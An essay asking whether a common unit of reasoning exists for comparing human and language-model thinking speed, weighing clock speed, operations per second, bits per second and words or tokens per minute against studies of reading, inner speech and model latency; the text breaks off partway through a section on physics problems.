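# Comparing the thinking speed of humans and machines: the search for a common unit of reasoning

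## What does it mean to say that a machine thinks faster than a person?

Thinking speed is the amount of thinking a person or machine does in a given time. Psychologists time people at mental tasks and engineers time computer programs, but writers who compare people with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, reach very different answers. Some hold that these programs already think ten to a hundred times faster than people, while others hold that they do not think faster at all.

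Part of the disagreement arises because speed is an amount of work divided by time. A person and a machine can both be timed with a stopwatch, but there is no agreed unit of reasoning, meaning a quantity of thinking that can be counted the same way in both. Distance has such a unit, so a runner and a car can both be measured in kilometres. Without one for thinking, the same two stopwatch readings are consistent with several different claims about speed.

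### One product, three ratios

To multiply 592 by 392, a person using the school method writes three rows (1,184, 53,280 and 177,600) and adds them to get 232,064. This takes 23 operations: nine one-digit multiplications and fourteen small additions, including carries. The written work contains 27 digits, including the two original numbers. We assume the person needs 60 seconds. This seems plausible because students in an experiment reported in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* had up to 50 seconds to work out each product mentally, and the largest problems were only four digits by one.

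A psychologist would record the person's response time, from when the problem is presented to when the person answers. In *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, a large study of simple sums, the clock stops when the participant presses the enter key. Response time therefore includes reading and moving as well as thinking, and reading can take up a large share of it. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of a problem correlated with response time at 0.669, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the analysis controls for length before comparing people with models. Timing is even less clear in older records. *Dead Reckonings* (2008) found that many reports of "lightning calculators", people famous for fast mental arithmetic, omit when the timing began and stopped.

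A language model works through a problem in tokens, which are pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It writes one token at a time, and each new token takes a forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers of the network. Models split numbers into tokens too. As Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?*, Meta's Llama 3 treats any whole number of up to three digits as one token, while Alibaba's Qwen models use one token for each digit.

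The model may write its answer straight away, in a few forward passes. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace. Developers train models to do this by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (Hu and Wang, 2026, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*). Suppose such a model writes 200 tokens, in which it runs the school method, runs it again as a check, and states the result. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* derives a rate of 50 tokens a second from a forward pass of about 20 milliseconds. At that rate, the model finishes in 4 seconds.

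| What one counts | Person, in 60 s | Model, in 4 s | Model's rate ÷ person's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Arithmetic operations | 23 | 46 | 30 |
| Tokens written (one per digit) | 27 | 200 | about 111 |

All three ratios follow correctly from the same two times. What happens is easier to see as a formula:

$$\frac{\text{machine's rate}}{\text{person's rate}} = \frac{t_{\text{person}}}{t_{\text{machine}}} \times \frac{W_{\text{machine}}}{W_{\text{person}}}$$

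Here $t$ is the time and $W$ is the amount of work in the chosen unit. The ratio of the times, measured with a stopwatch, is 15. The ratio of the amounts is 1, 2 or 7.4, depending on the unit. The speed ratio is human time divided by machine time, so values above 1 mean that the machine is faster, but it is meaningful only if both did the same work at the same quality.

It is not obvious that they did. The model went through the sum twice, which one could call care or waste. And the comparison gets much worse if the model skips the trace. Bolton and colleagues gave several small models the bare problem and room for ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit products right, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%. Ten tokens at the rate assumed above take a fifth of a second, so if any answer counts, the ratio jumps to 300. But most of those answers are wrong, and asking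 again would not help, because the experimenters had the models always choose the most probable next token, which gives the same wrong answer every time. (Larger commercial models do better at arithmetic. They also often hand big calculations to a separate tool, and then it is a calculator that one is timing.)

Without a trace of the steps, the operations can't be counted either. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two versions of Llama 2, given the same product, predicted the first digit of 232,064 confidently and correctly but got the last digit wrong, although it requires only 2 × 2. The school method produces the last digit first, so the models were not carrying out its 23 operations. They may have relied partly on stored answers, and nobody knows how many operations they performed.

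### A thousand copies

If a thousand copies of the reasoning model each work on a different product, they give a thousand answers after 4 seconds, and somebody could report that the machine works 15,000 times as fast as the person. Engineers distinguish latency from throughput. Latency is the delay until one result is ready, which is still 4 seconds. Throughput is the number of results finished per unit of time, including those computed in parallel, and it has increased a thousandfold.

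A machine's throughput is easy to increase. *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single request keeps only a small fraction of a graphics processor busy and that, since the model is already in the processor's memory, the operator can run a batch of requests together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers what would follow if effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grew tenfold every year for a decade. For each model instance running today, operators could then hypothetically run more instances than there are people.

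Running more instances of a model does not finish any one chain of thought sooner, because each step in a reasoning trace must wait for the one before it. The model needs token 100 in its input before it can compute token 101. The same is true of people. A thousand clerks would also finish a thousand products in a minute, so the ratio between a thousand copies of the model and a thousand clerks is again 15.

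Copies do help when a problem can be split. Three clerks could each work out one row of 592 × 392, though someone would then have to add the rows from right to left, because each carry depends on the column before it. Copies also help when many short attempts can replace one long one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tests this on MiniF2F and ProofNet, two collections of mathematical statements to prove, where a program can verify each proof. Parallel attempts without a trace slightly beat a single attempt with a full trace (36.4% against 34.8% on MiniF2F, 6.9% against 5.5% on ProofNet), and latency fell by factors of 6.5 and 7.2. This qualifies the rule that copies only add throughput, but the gain came from replacing the long chain with a different method, and it depends on the verifier. Without one, someone has to work out which attempt is right, which also takes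 time.

### Fewer steps or faster steps

*Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), a paper on chatbots that think while the user is typing, models latency as the number of tokens the model writes divided by its tokens per second. This is the same as multiplying the number of serial steps by the time each step takes. For example, 200 steps of 0.02 seconds each take 4 seconds. Better hardware shortens each step, while a better method needs fewer steps, so a single figure for speed combines two different kinds of improvement.

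In *Exstill* (2026), chip designers describe an extreme case of faster hardware, silicon dedicated to particular small models. They claim that it writes tokens 38 times faster than a graphics processor, so that a trace of 2,000 tokens takes a tenth of a second, though it still has 2,000 steps. Turning on a model's reasoning mode changes the number of steps without making the chip slower. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), that change made some models take more than ten times as long, and one of them wrote 21 times as many tokens.

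Proposals for speeding up models usually combine faster thinking with less thinking. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ten ways to reduce latency, including higher clock speeds, specialised chips, terser phrasing and compressing a long trace into a few forward passes. The essay's guess is that a programming task that took 1,500 milliseconds on 2025 technology might take about 10. How much of that 150-fold gain would come from faster thinking rather than less thinking depends on the mix of methods.

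A person can change method too. Someone multiplying 592 by 392 may notice that 392 is 400 minus 8 and compute 236,800 − 4,736. This takes six one-digit multiplications instead of the school method's nine, though the brain is no faster than before. An engineer can count a model's forward passes and time each one, but can measure only a person's response time, which could consist of many quick steps or a few slow ones. I think this asymmetry is the hardest part of the problem.

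### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

The best-known definition of a faster mind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definition of a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom distinguished it from collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any current system, and from quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. Speed superintelligence corresponds roughly to low latency, and collective superintelligence to high throughput. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times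 sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner.

Bostrom's simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage in which he says that an emulation at ten thousand times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that one at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day (eight million hours is about 913 years). The choice of unit does not matter for an emulation, because it goes through the same steps as the brain, makes the same mistakes and produces the same words. The ratio of their amounts of work is therefore 1 whatever one counts, and the first emulation is ten thousand times faster than a person whether one counts operations, words or theses.

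Language models do not fit Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to do everything a human intellect can do. Their abilities differ from those of people and vary from task to task. Qwen3.5-2B got about two thirds of the products right for numbers of up to two digits, but about a quarter for three-digit numbers. A model has no speed on a problem it cannot solve, since no amount of waiting produces the answer. Comparing a real model with a person therefore gives a list of speed ratios, one for each task, with gaps where the model cannot do the task. Averaging the list would require weights, and setting them, for example by deciding how many multiplications equal one legal argument, would already require the missing common unit.

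Speed and ability can also be traded for each other. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) asks whether the faster of two agents with identical behaviour is more intelligent. This question assumes identical behaviour, just as Bostrom's definition assumes equal ability. But the paper also notes that speeding up an agent leads to more intelligent decisions. An agent that has to answer by a deadline can use its extra speed to think further, so an observer timing it sees a better answer in the same amount of time.

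### Five tests for a unit

A unit of reasoning that solved these problems would have to pass five tests.

1. One can count it in both a person and a machine, by the same rule. A reasoning trace is easy to count. Silent thought leaves nothing on the page.

2. It measures work and not output. When Conde and colleagues gave five models 660 multiple-choice questions, the two that were slowest per token were among the quickest to finish, because they wrote less. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the reason has nothing to do with their age. Hu and Wang, who use token counts themselves, call them a coarse proxy for computation.

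3. It holds quality fixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is much faster than the company's other models, as Willison (2026) confirmed from his own trial, but it is also a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so its speed does not come from faster hardware alone. The test applies to people as well. On the hardest level of mental arithmetic in *Math skills and microstructure of the middle longitudinal fasciculus*, average times ran from about 7 to 14 seconds, and the average share of correct answers from 0.36 to 0.81.

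4. It gives similar ratios across tasks. If a unit makes the machine 15 times faster at multiplication and half as fast at planning a journey, it says more about the tasks than about the thinkers. There is no natural cut-off here. A spread of a factor of two would do little harm, and a spread of a thousand would make any single ratio meaningless.

5. It separates method from hardware, so that one can tell whether a gain came from fewer steps or from faster ones. The person who spots the shortcut and the model that moves to a quicker chip both finish sooner, for different reasons.

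Answers and written words are easy to count in both a person and a machine, but they measure the output of thinking rather than the work itself. The work is harder to compare because an engineer can count a machine's operations exactly, while a psychologist has to infer a person's steps from the time they take.

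## Can clock speed, raw computation or bits per second serve as the unit?

Clock speed is the easiest figure to compare. A processor's clock is a regular electrical signal that paces its work. In the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models, it ticks about a billion times a second, or 1 GHz. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, fire between 1 and 100 times a second. By this ratio, the machine is ten million to a billion times faster.

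*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a January 2024 post by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, disputes the claim that existing models already think many orders of magnitude faster than people because their chips have higher clock speeds. A comment under the post attributes the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who used a less crude version of it in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky was talking about what processors could do once they ran the brain's algorithm instead of spreadsheets.

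### From ticks to tokens

A clock tick lasts about a nanosecond, which is too short for a GPU to do anything useful. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest store of fast memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. A forward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which multiply and add large grids of numbers. Even the smallest of these takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes at least about 100 microseconds.

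Erdil then assumes a model of about 100 layers, with two multiplications per layer that must wait for the one before:

$$100\ \mu\text{s} \times 200 = 20\ \text{ms per token, or 50 tokens a second}$$

At 50 tokens a second, an A100 running at 1.41 GHz goes through about 28 million clock ticks per token. Comparing tokens with neural firings would erase the machine's advantage, since neurons fire 1 to 100 times a second. That comparison is no better than comparing clock ticks with firings, because nobody has shown that a token corresponds to a firing. A commenter raised a similar objection about the brain, that the 10 milliseconds to 1 second between firings isn't the timescale of useful mental work either. The reply was that this is another reason to drop the metric.

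The 20 milliseconds are an estimate of how operators ran large models economically at the time, and the figure moves with the assumptions. Erdil supposes that the chip computes two parts of each layer side by side. Without that trick there are about twice as many serial multiplications, and the rate falls to about 25 tokens a second. In the other direction, an operator who didn't mind leaving most of the hardware idle could in principle spread the model over many chips and use much smaller multiplications. Two hundred of the 4.5-microsecond kind take 0.9 milliseconds, or over 1,000 tokens a second, if one ignores the time needed to pass results between chips. (Providers have since gone well past 50.)

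### Faster hardware

One commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running models, considered an extreme case of idle hardware in which every weight in the network (an adjustable number that the model multiplies by) has its own multiplier. He calculated that for a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor. Such a machine could run each layer at close to the chip's clock speed, which he put at one to two million times the speed of the brain.

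A reply objected that a single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and because no signal could cross it faster than light, its clock could run at only about 300 kHz. The engineer answered that designers would use some 10,000 chips with optical links, each keeping its fast clock. But signals would then take time to travel between chips, which would delay each token in much the same way. He also conceded that nobody would build such a machine soon, because slower hardware shared among many users earns more money. Both sides' arithmetic was rough, and the million-fold figure deserves little weight, but the exchange makes it plausible that dedicated hardware could cut latency a great deal.

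Another defence treats clock speed as a stand-in for how much power the hardware uses for its volume. A high-end processor gives off around 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, about 100,000 times as much as a brain, which gives off about 0.01. On this view, anyone who gets the brain's algorithm to run on silicon could make it run much faster. Erdil's own figures reduce the margin, because they have an H100 using 700 watts for roughly the computation that a brain does on 20. If silicon needs 35 times the energy per operation, the factor of 100,000 falls to about 3,000, which is still large. But this argument is about machines that don't exist yet, and it doesn't provide a way to measure the speed of a language model that works differently from a brain.

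### The brain's operations per second

Erdil prefers to compare amounts of computation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. He assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second, about as many as an H100, and that a forward pass of a leading model of early 2024 needs between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup>. On these figures, a brain would have enough capacity to run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, which is 20 to 200 times the model's actual speed of 50. Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

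This calculation compares the brain's throughput with the model's latency. An H100 also performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the same division would give it 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, but by Erdil's other calculation it can write only 50 a second in series. A brain would be even slower, taking two seconds per token if each of the 200 serial steps took one firing of a neuron, at 100 firings a second. At such speeds, a quick human reaction has time for only about a hundred steps. The division shows that a brain does an enormous amount in parallel, which is compatible with a slow train of thought.

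The figure of 10<sup>15</sup> is also very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate it:

- add up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- take a part of the brain that existing programs can roughly imitate, such as the retina, and scale up
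- work out the most computation that the brain's energy budget would allow under the laws of physics
- infer computation from how much the parts of the brain communicate.

Carlsmith puts most weight on modelling the mechanisms and finds 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>. These values give very different answers when used in Erdil's division.

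| Brain's operations per second | Tokens a second it could run | Brain's rate ÷ model's 50 tokens a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 to 100 | 0.2 to 2 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 to 200 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 100,000 to 1 million | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 to 10 billion | 20 million to 200 million |

The model may be five times faster than the brain at the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range and 20,000 times slower at the top. Better neuroscience could narrow this range, but the figure would still be an estimate of how much computation is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith says that it is not the one number "equivalent" to the brain, and that the most efficient way of doing the same tasks need not resemble the brain's. If simulating a neuron turned out to take ten times as many operations as expected, Erdil's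 division would give a brain speed ten times higher, even though people's thinking had not changed.

A commenter on Erdil's post noted that a chip's operations per second measure work a user can get out of it, such as multiplying two numbers, whereas the same unit applied to a brain is a guess at what happens inside. On Erdil's figure, the brain of the person who spent 60 seconds on 592 × 392 performed 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, but the person carried out only 23 arithmetic operations. The model used between 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to produce its 200 tokens. Most of the operations in both brain and model went on things other than the multiplication, and no one can say what share was reasoning.

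### Signals between neurons

Counting arithmetic also leaves out the time spent moving numbers around, which takes up many of the ticks in Erdil's account of the A100. Carlsmith assumes there is enough memory and communication, though he notes that they are often the real bottleneck. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) measures communication directly, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark times how long a computer takes to search outwards from one point in a huge random network until it has followed every link, or edge, between points.

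A brain can't run this test, but it is a network, with neurons as the points and synapses, the junctions between them, as the links. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated the brain's speed by multiplying its number of synapses by the average number of signals each carries per second. With 180 to 320 trillion synapses, this gives 18 to 640 trillion signals a second. Sequoia, the top supercomputer on the benchmark in 2014, managed about 23 trillion, so by this estimate the brain is between slightly slower than Sequoia and 28 times as fast.

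Measuring communication has some advantages over counting operations. Researchers understand how neurons send signals over long distances much better than how neurons compute. The high and low estimates differ by a factor of 36, compared with a factor of 10,000 across Carlsmith's plausible range. Communication is also an independent check, because a machine could have plenty of arithmetic capacity and still be unable to get data to the right place in time.

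The comparison assumes that following one link is equivalent to one neural signal, and it ignores what happens inside a neuron. The networks also differ in shape, since a neuron has several thousand links on average and a point in the benchmark has 32. A more serious problem for a unit of reasoning is that the total is again a throughput, summed over the whole brain. When someone multiplies 592 by 392, their synapses also carry signals for breathing, posture and hearing, and they would still carry trillions of signals a second if the person were daydreaming.

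### Faster at what?

If counts taken inside the hardware don't isolate reasoning, one could instead compare how quickly humans and machines do the same task. One commenter under Erdil's post claimed that whenever AI has been able to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than humans. Another estimated that language models are 10 to 100 times faster than humans on tasks both can solve.

A reply objected that "far faster" covers very different numbers. A person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second, and a model at 50 tokens a second writes about 20, whereas at multiplying 32-bit whole numbers a computer is at least ten billion times faster than a person. Erdil also suspected that the claim is true by definition, because people say that AI can do a task only once it beats the best humans under normal conditions. In 1997, he pointed out, a chess program on a home computer could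 play at the level of the top humans if it had orders of magnitude more time than they did. Hardly anyone described this as superhuman chess done slowly. (Another commenter doubted the example, since human players also made better use of extra time than the programs of that period did.)

Erdil's main answer is that there is a tradeoff between quality and serial speed. A program can produce random tokens extremely quickly, and GPT-3.5 took less time per token than GPT-4, but he would say that GPT-4 thinks faster on hard tasks. He argued that, by his critics' logic, a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter with the 10-to-100-times estimate accepted this for the tasks a calculator can do, and proposed comparing two systems on the harder of the tasks both can solve.

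That seems a reasonable way to choose tasks, and it excludes the calculator, which can't do any of the hard ones. But it still gives a separate stopwatch ratio for each task rather than a common unit.

### Ten bits a second

Information theory can put different tasks on one scale. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of eight takes three such questions, or three bits. Psychologists adopted the measure soon after Claude Shannon published the theory in 1948. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction time grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of options. Going from two options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight, as if people took in information at a constant rate.

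Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected such rates from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. They suggest that the method can also compare brains with machines. Their leading example is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. Taking a word as five characters, that is ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry almost 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average, so

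$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

The typist really does depend on this predictability, and slows down a lot when the text is a random string.

One might blame the fingers for the low rate. Zheng and Meister's reply is the sport of solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, in which the player first studies the cube and then turns it without looking. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the player studied the cube for about 5.5. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second without having to turn it into a solution by hand. (The paper prints the number of arrangements as 4.3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The correct power is 19, which agrees with the 65 bits, so the rate stands.)

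The rates in their table run from 4.9 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects, a tenfold spread that is small for this subject. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives an even narrower range of 5 to 20, which excludes the paper's figures for reading (28 to 45) and for speech in 17 languages (39). The figure for listening to English is only 13. This threefold gap between speech and listening probably comes more from how much predictability each calculation subtracts than from any difference between speaking and listening themselves.

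A model that writes 20 words a second produces 100 bits a second by the typist's rule, which makes it ten times faster than a person. The machine was at least ten million times faster when measured by clock speed, and 20 to 200 times slower by Erdil's count of operations.

### What the ten bits leave out

Several critics think 10 bits a second is far too low. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, found the case for conscious tasks "airtight" but expected much higher rates if the estimate included unconscious processes such as walking. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculated that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints, ten possible positions for each and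 ten readings a second.

That figure is an upper limit for the positions it considers, because it treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely at every reading. In practice, an elbow that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent. Zheng and Meister also leave such detail out on principle, because they count only differences that matter to the task. The force with which a typist strikes a key is therefore noise. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a Rubik's cube. Turning one face involves grip, muscle coordination and constant correction by touch, but only the choice of which face to turn adds to the rate. The rate also excludes what speaker and listener both already know, even though a few words can call up a great deal of it.

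If we count unconscious activity, the number of bits depends on where we measure. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and that a single neuron in the cortex, firing only a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. A typist's rate is therefore over a billion bits a second at the eye and 10 at the fingers, and the thinking happens somewhere between those two points.

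When comparing reasoning, what a bit rate counts matters more than how high it is. It counts the information in the answer, not the work of reaching it. Paradromics gives the example of a person sorting pictures into cats and dogs, who produces one bit per picture however much work the visual system did. The same is true of the multiplication in the previous section. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so the answer 232,064 carries at most about 20 bits. The person who took 60 seconds to work it out scores a third of a bit per second, while someone who copies it from a sheet of paper in two seconds scores 10 without doing any arithmetic. The model scores 5 bits per second, 15 times the rate of the person who did the multiplication, which is the same ratio the stopwatch gave.

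Strictly speaking, even 20 bits is too high, because the product follows from the two numbers and so carries no information for anyone who knows the question and can multiply. The same is true of any valid deduction from known premises, and of the whole trace of a model that always chooses the most probable next token, since the prompt determines that trace. *Information Theory and Cognition* gives a general reason for such problems. Information theory deals with the whole set of messages that someone might have sent, while the study of thinking usually concerns one particular message. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits by choosing one, whether the choice takes a second or an hour.

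Slow output also doesn't prove slow thinking. Jiang points out that existing estimates all come from behaviour produced through a body and a fixed task, so they don't show whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside. He doubts this stream could be orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at their present pace, but he treats its speed as an open empirical question. Answering it would require some record of the steps between the question and the answer. People produce a partial record when they talk through a problem aloud, and reasoning models produce one whenever they write a trace.

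## Can words or tokens serve as the unit?

A person who thinks aloud produces words, and a reasoning model writes its trace in tokens. By a common rule, four tokens equal about three English words, so words per minute could serve as a shared measure of speed. A model's rate is easy to measure by counting the tokens and timing the output. But people do most of their thinking silently, and the word rate of silent thought is much harder to establish than their reading or speaking rate.

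### Reading and speaking

The best measurements are of reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Non-fiction is slower because its words are longer. Reading aloud averages 183 words a minute, and narrators record audiobooks at 140 to 180.

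Psychologists had long put the normal rate for silent reading at 300 words a minute. Some of the support for that figure came from tests with easy material. In one test, students read 30-word paragraphs at primary-school level, each with a word near the end that did not fit, and ticked off as many of these words as they could in 1.75 minutes. They read about 309 words a minute. On a similar test with longer, college-level paragraphs, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The harder test also lasted six minutes, which may explain part of the gap. Students presumably had to think more about each word of the harder text, but their thinking would look slower if measured in words per minute.

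One might suppose that the eyes set the limit. They stop about four times a second and take in about seven letters at each stop, which works out at 280 words a minute if a word and its space take up six characters. But listening has a similar ceiling. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies found that people still understand recordings well at up to 275 words a minute. The reading researcher Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, and his participants took in the most per minute at around 300, whether they read or listened. (Another experiment put the best rate for listening at only 200.)

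The similar ceilings make it plausible that understanding language limits the pace more than the eyes do. Still, this is the pace at which people follow someone else's reasoning, which can be much faster than working it out, since a proof that takes a minute to read may have taken its author a month to find.

### Talking to oneself

Inner speech, or talking silently to oneself, seems closer to what we want to measure. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) also calls it verbal thinking. Estimates of its speed range from slightly faster than ordinary speech to more than 4,000 words a minute.

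The low estimate comes from *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016). Twenty adults produced the first sentence that came to mind, either silently or aloud, and timed themselves. The silent sentences were slightly but reliably faster, which fits the idea that moving the lips and tongue takes some time. The researchers want physical measurements to check the self-timing.

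The high estimate comes from an older study, *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990), in which people solved verbal problems silently while Korba recorded the activity of their speech muscles. The participants reported the fragments of inner speech they had used, then expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, gives the results as 380 words a minute for the fragments and about 4,200 for the full statements.

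At these rates, a person who solves a problem in two seconds reports about 13 words of inner speech and then needs about 140 words to explain their thinking. Reading that explanation aloud would take about 46 seconds, so nobody recited it in two seconds, even silently. The 140-word figure measures how much a participant can say afterwards, so someone who gives a longer explanation gets a higher "speed" for the same thought.

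The count of fragments correlated with the activity of the speech muscles, which gives it some physical support. But the correlation was stronger when participants solved simple problems quickly, so the count is least trustworthy for long and difficult reasoning, where a unit would be most useful.

Psychologists call the difference between a fragment and a full sentence condensation. It is one of three dimensions in *The ConDialInt Model*, a theory in which inner speech ranges from a bare meaning, without sound or grammar, to a complete sentence in an inner voice. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Netsell and colleagues timed complete sentences while Korba's participants mostly had fragments. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a proposal to drop condensation from the theory on the grounds that experimenters can neither manipulate nor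 measure it. If condensation can't be measured, nobody can say how many words of full sentences a given fragment represents.

Some people also report having no inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering verbal material and judging rhymes, but the amount of inner speech people reported was unrelated to how well they switched between tasks. A measure in words per minute would give somebody with no inner speech a thinking speed of zero. It would also have given a low score to Einstein, who told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that he thought in images and muscular sensations and had to search for words afterwards, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Inside the AI Industry's Most Expensive Mistake*. This evidence relies on introspection, a weak guide to how thinking works, but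 it suggests that a word rate covers only part of human thought.

### Converting thought into tokens

Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, needed a single figure for the speed of human thought to forecast how language models would compare with people in 2030. He chose Korba's 380 words a minute, which is about 500 tokens a minute at four tokens to three words. He dates Korba's experiment to 2016, but it appeared in 1990.

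He argued that most of the available figures fall between 300 and 400 words a minute. He had 300 for reading, about 400 for listening to speeded-up speech and 380 for inner fragments. Ordinary speech, at 160, and Korba's full statements, at 4,200, fell outside that range. Brysbaert's review weakens this argument because it puts reading at 238 to 260. Since listening comprehension holds up to about 275, the figure of 380 depends mainly on one experiment in which people counted their own fragments.

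David Gilmore's "thought-hour" sets an hour of human thought at 10,000 tokens. That is 167 tokens or 125 words a minute, a third of Steinhardt's rate and slower than most people talk. This difference affects any forecast that converts tokens into years of human work. Steinhardt estimated that the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could have run the model for about 3,400 years of human-speed thinking. By Gilmore's conversion, the same number of tokens would equal about 10,000 years.

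In April 2023, Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly his figure for humans, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo at 1,641, about three times as fast. He thought further increases in speed would bring little practical benefit, so his median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with half of his probability between 0.5 and 20 times.

At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) running on ordinary GPUs for a single user produces 6,000 tokens, or 4,500 words, a minute. That is 12 times Steinhardt's figure for a person, though the ratio depends on the human rate used. The assumed speed is twice the rate in Erdil's latency calculation.

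| Human rate | Words a minute | Model's rate ÷ human rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gilmore's thought-hour | 125 | 36 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 28 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 25 |
| Silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 19 |
| Inner speech, fragments | 380 | 12 |
| Inner speech, full statements | 4,200 | 1.1 |

Depending on the row, the same model is about as fast as a person or 36 times as fast.

The speed of a commercial model also changes while the model stays the same. A commenter under Steinhardt's post reported that a later version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release and at only 1,200 some time later. By Steinhardt's conversion, it slowed from 6 times human speed to 2.4 times, most likely because more users were sharing the hardware, which doesn't affect how the model reasons.

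Operators can also trade throughput for lower latency. Steinhardt calculates that splitting a model across more chips could make one copy *k*² times faster while cutting throughput by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, hardware that runs 125 copies at five times human speed could instead run one copy at 125 times human speed. He expects the method to work up to a speed-up of at least 100.

Small models on special chips need a separate comparison. Exstill, the dedicated silicon from the first section, would write 900,000 words a minute if it reached the 20,000 tokens a second that its designers claim. That is about 2,400 times Steinhardt's human rate. But a small model can't solve everything that a frontier model can, so it would be misleading to pair this speed with a frontier model's answers.

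### The physicist's hundred tokens

A model that writes 12 times faster than a person thinks will still finish later if it writes more than 12 times as much. In an example from physics, *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 380 new problems that look laborious but that an expert can solve quickly by applying a principle such as symmetry or a conservation law.

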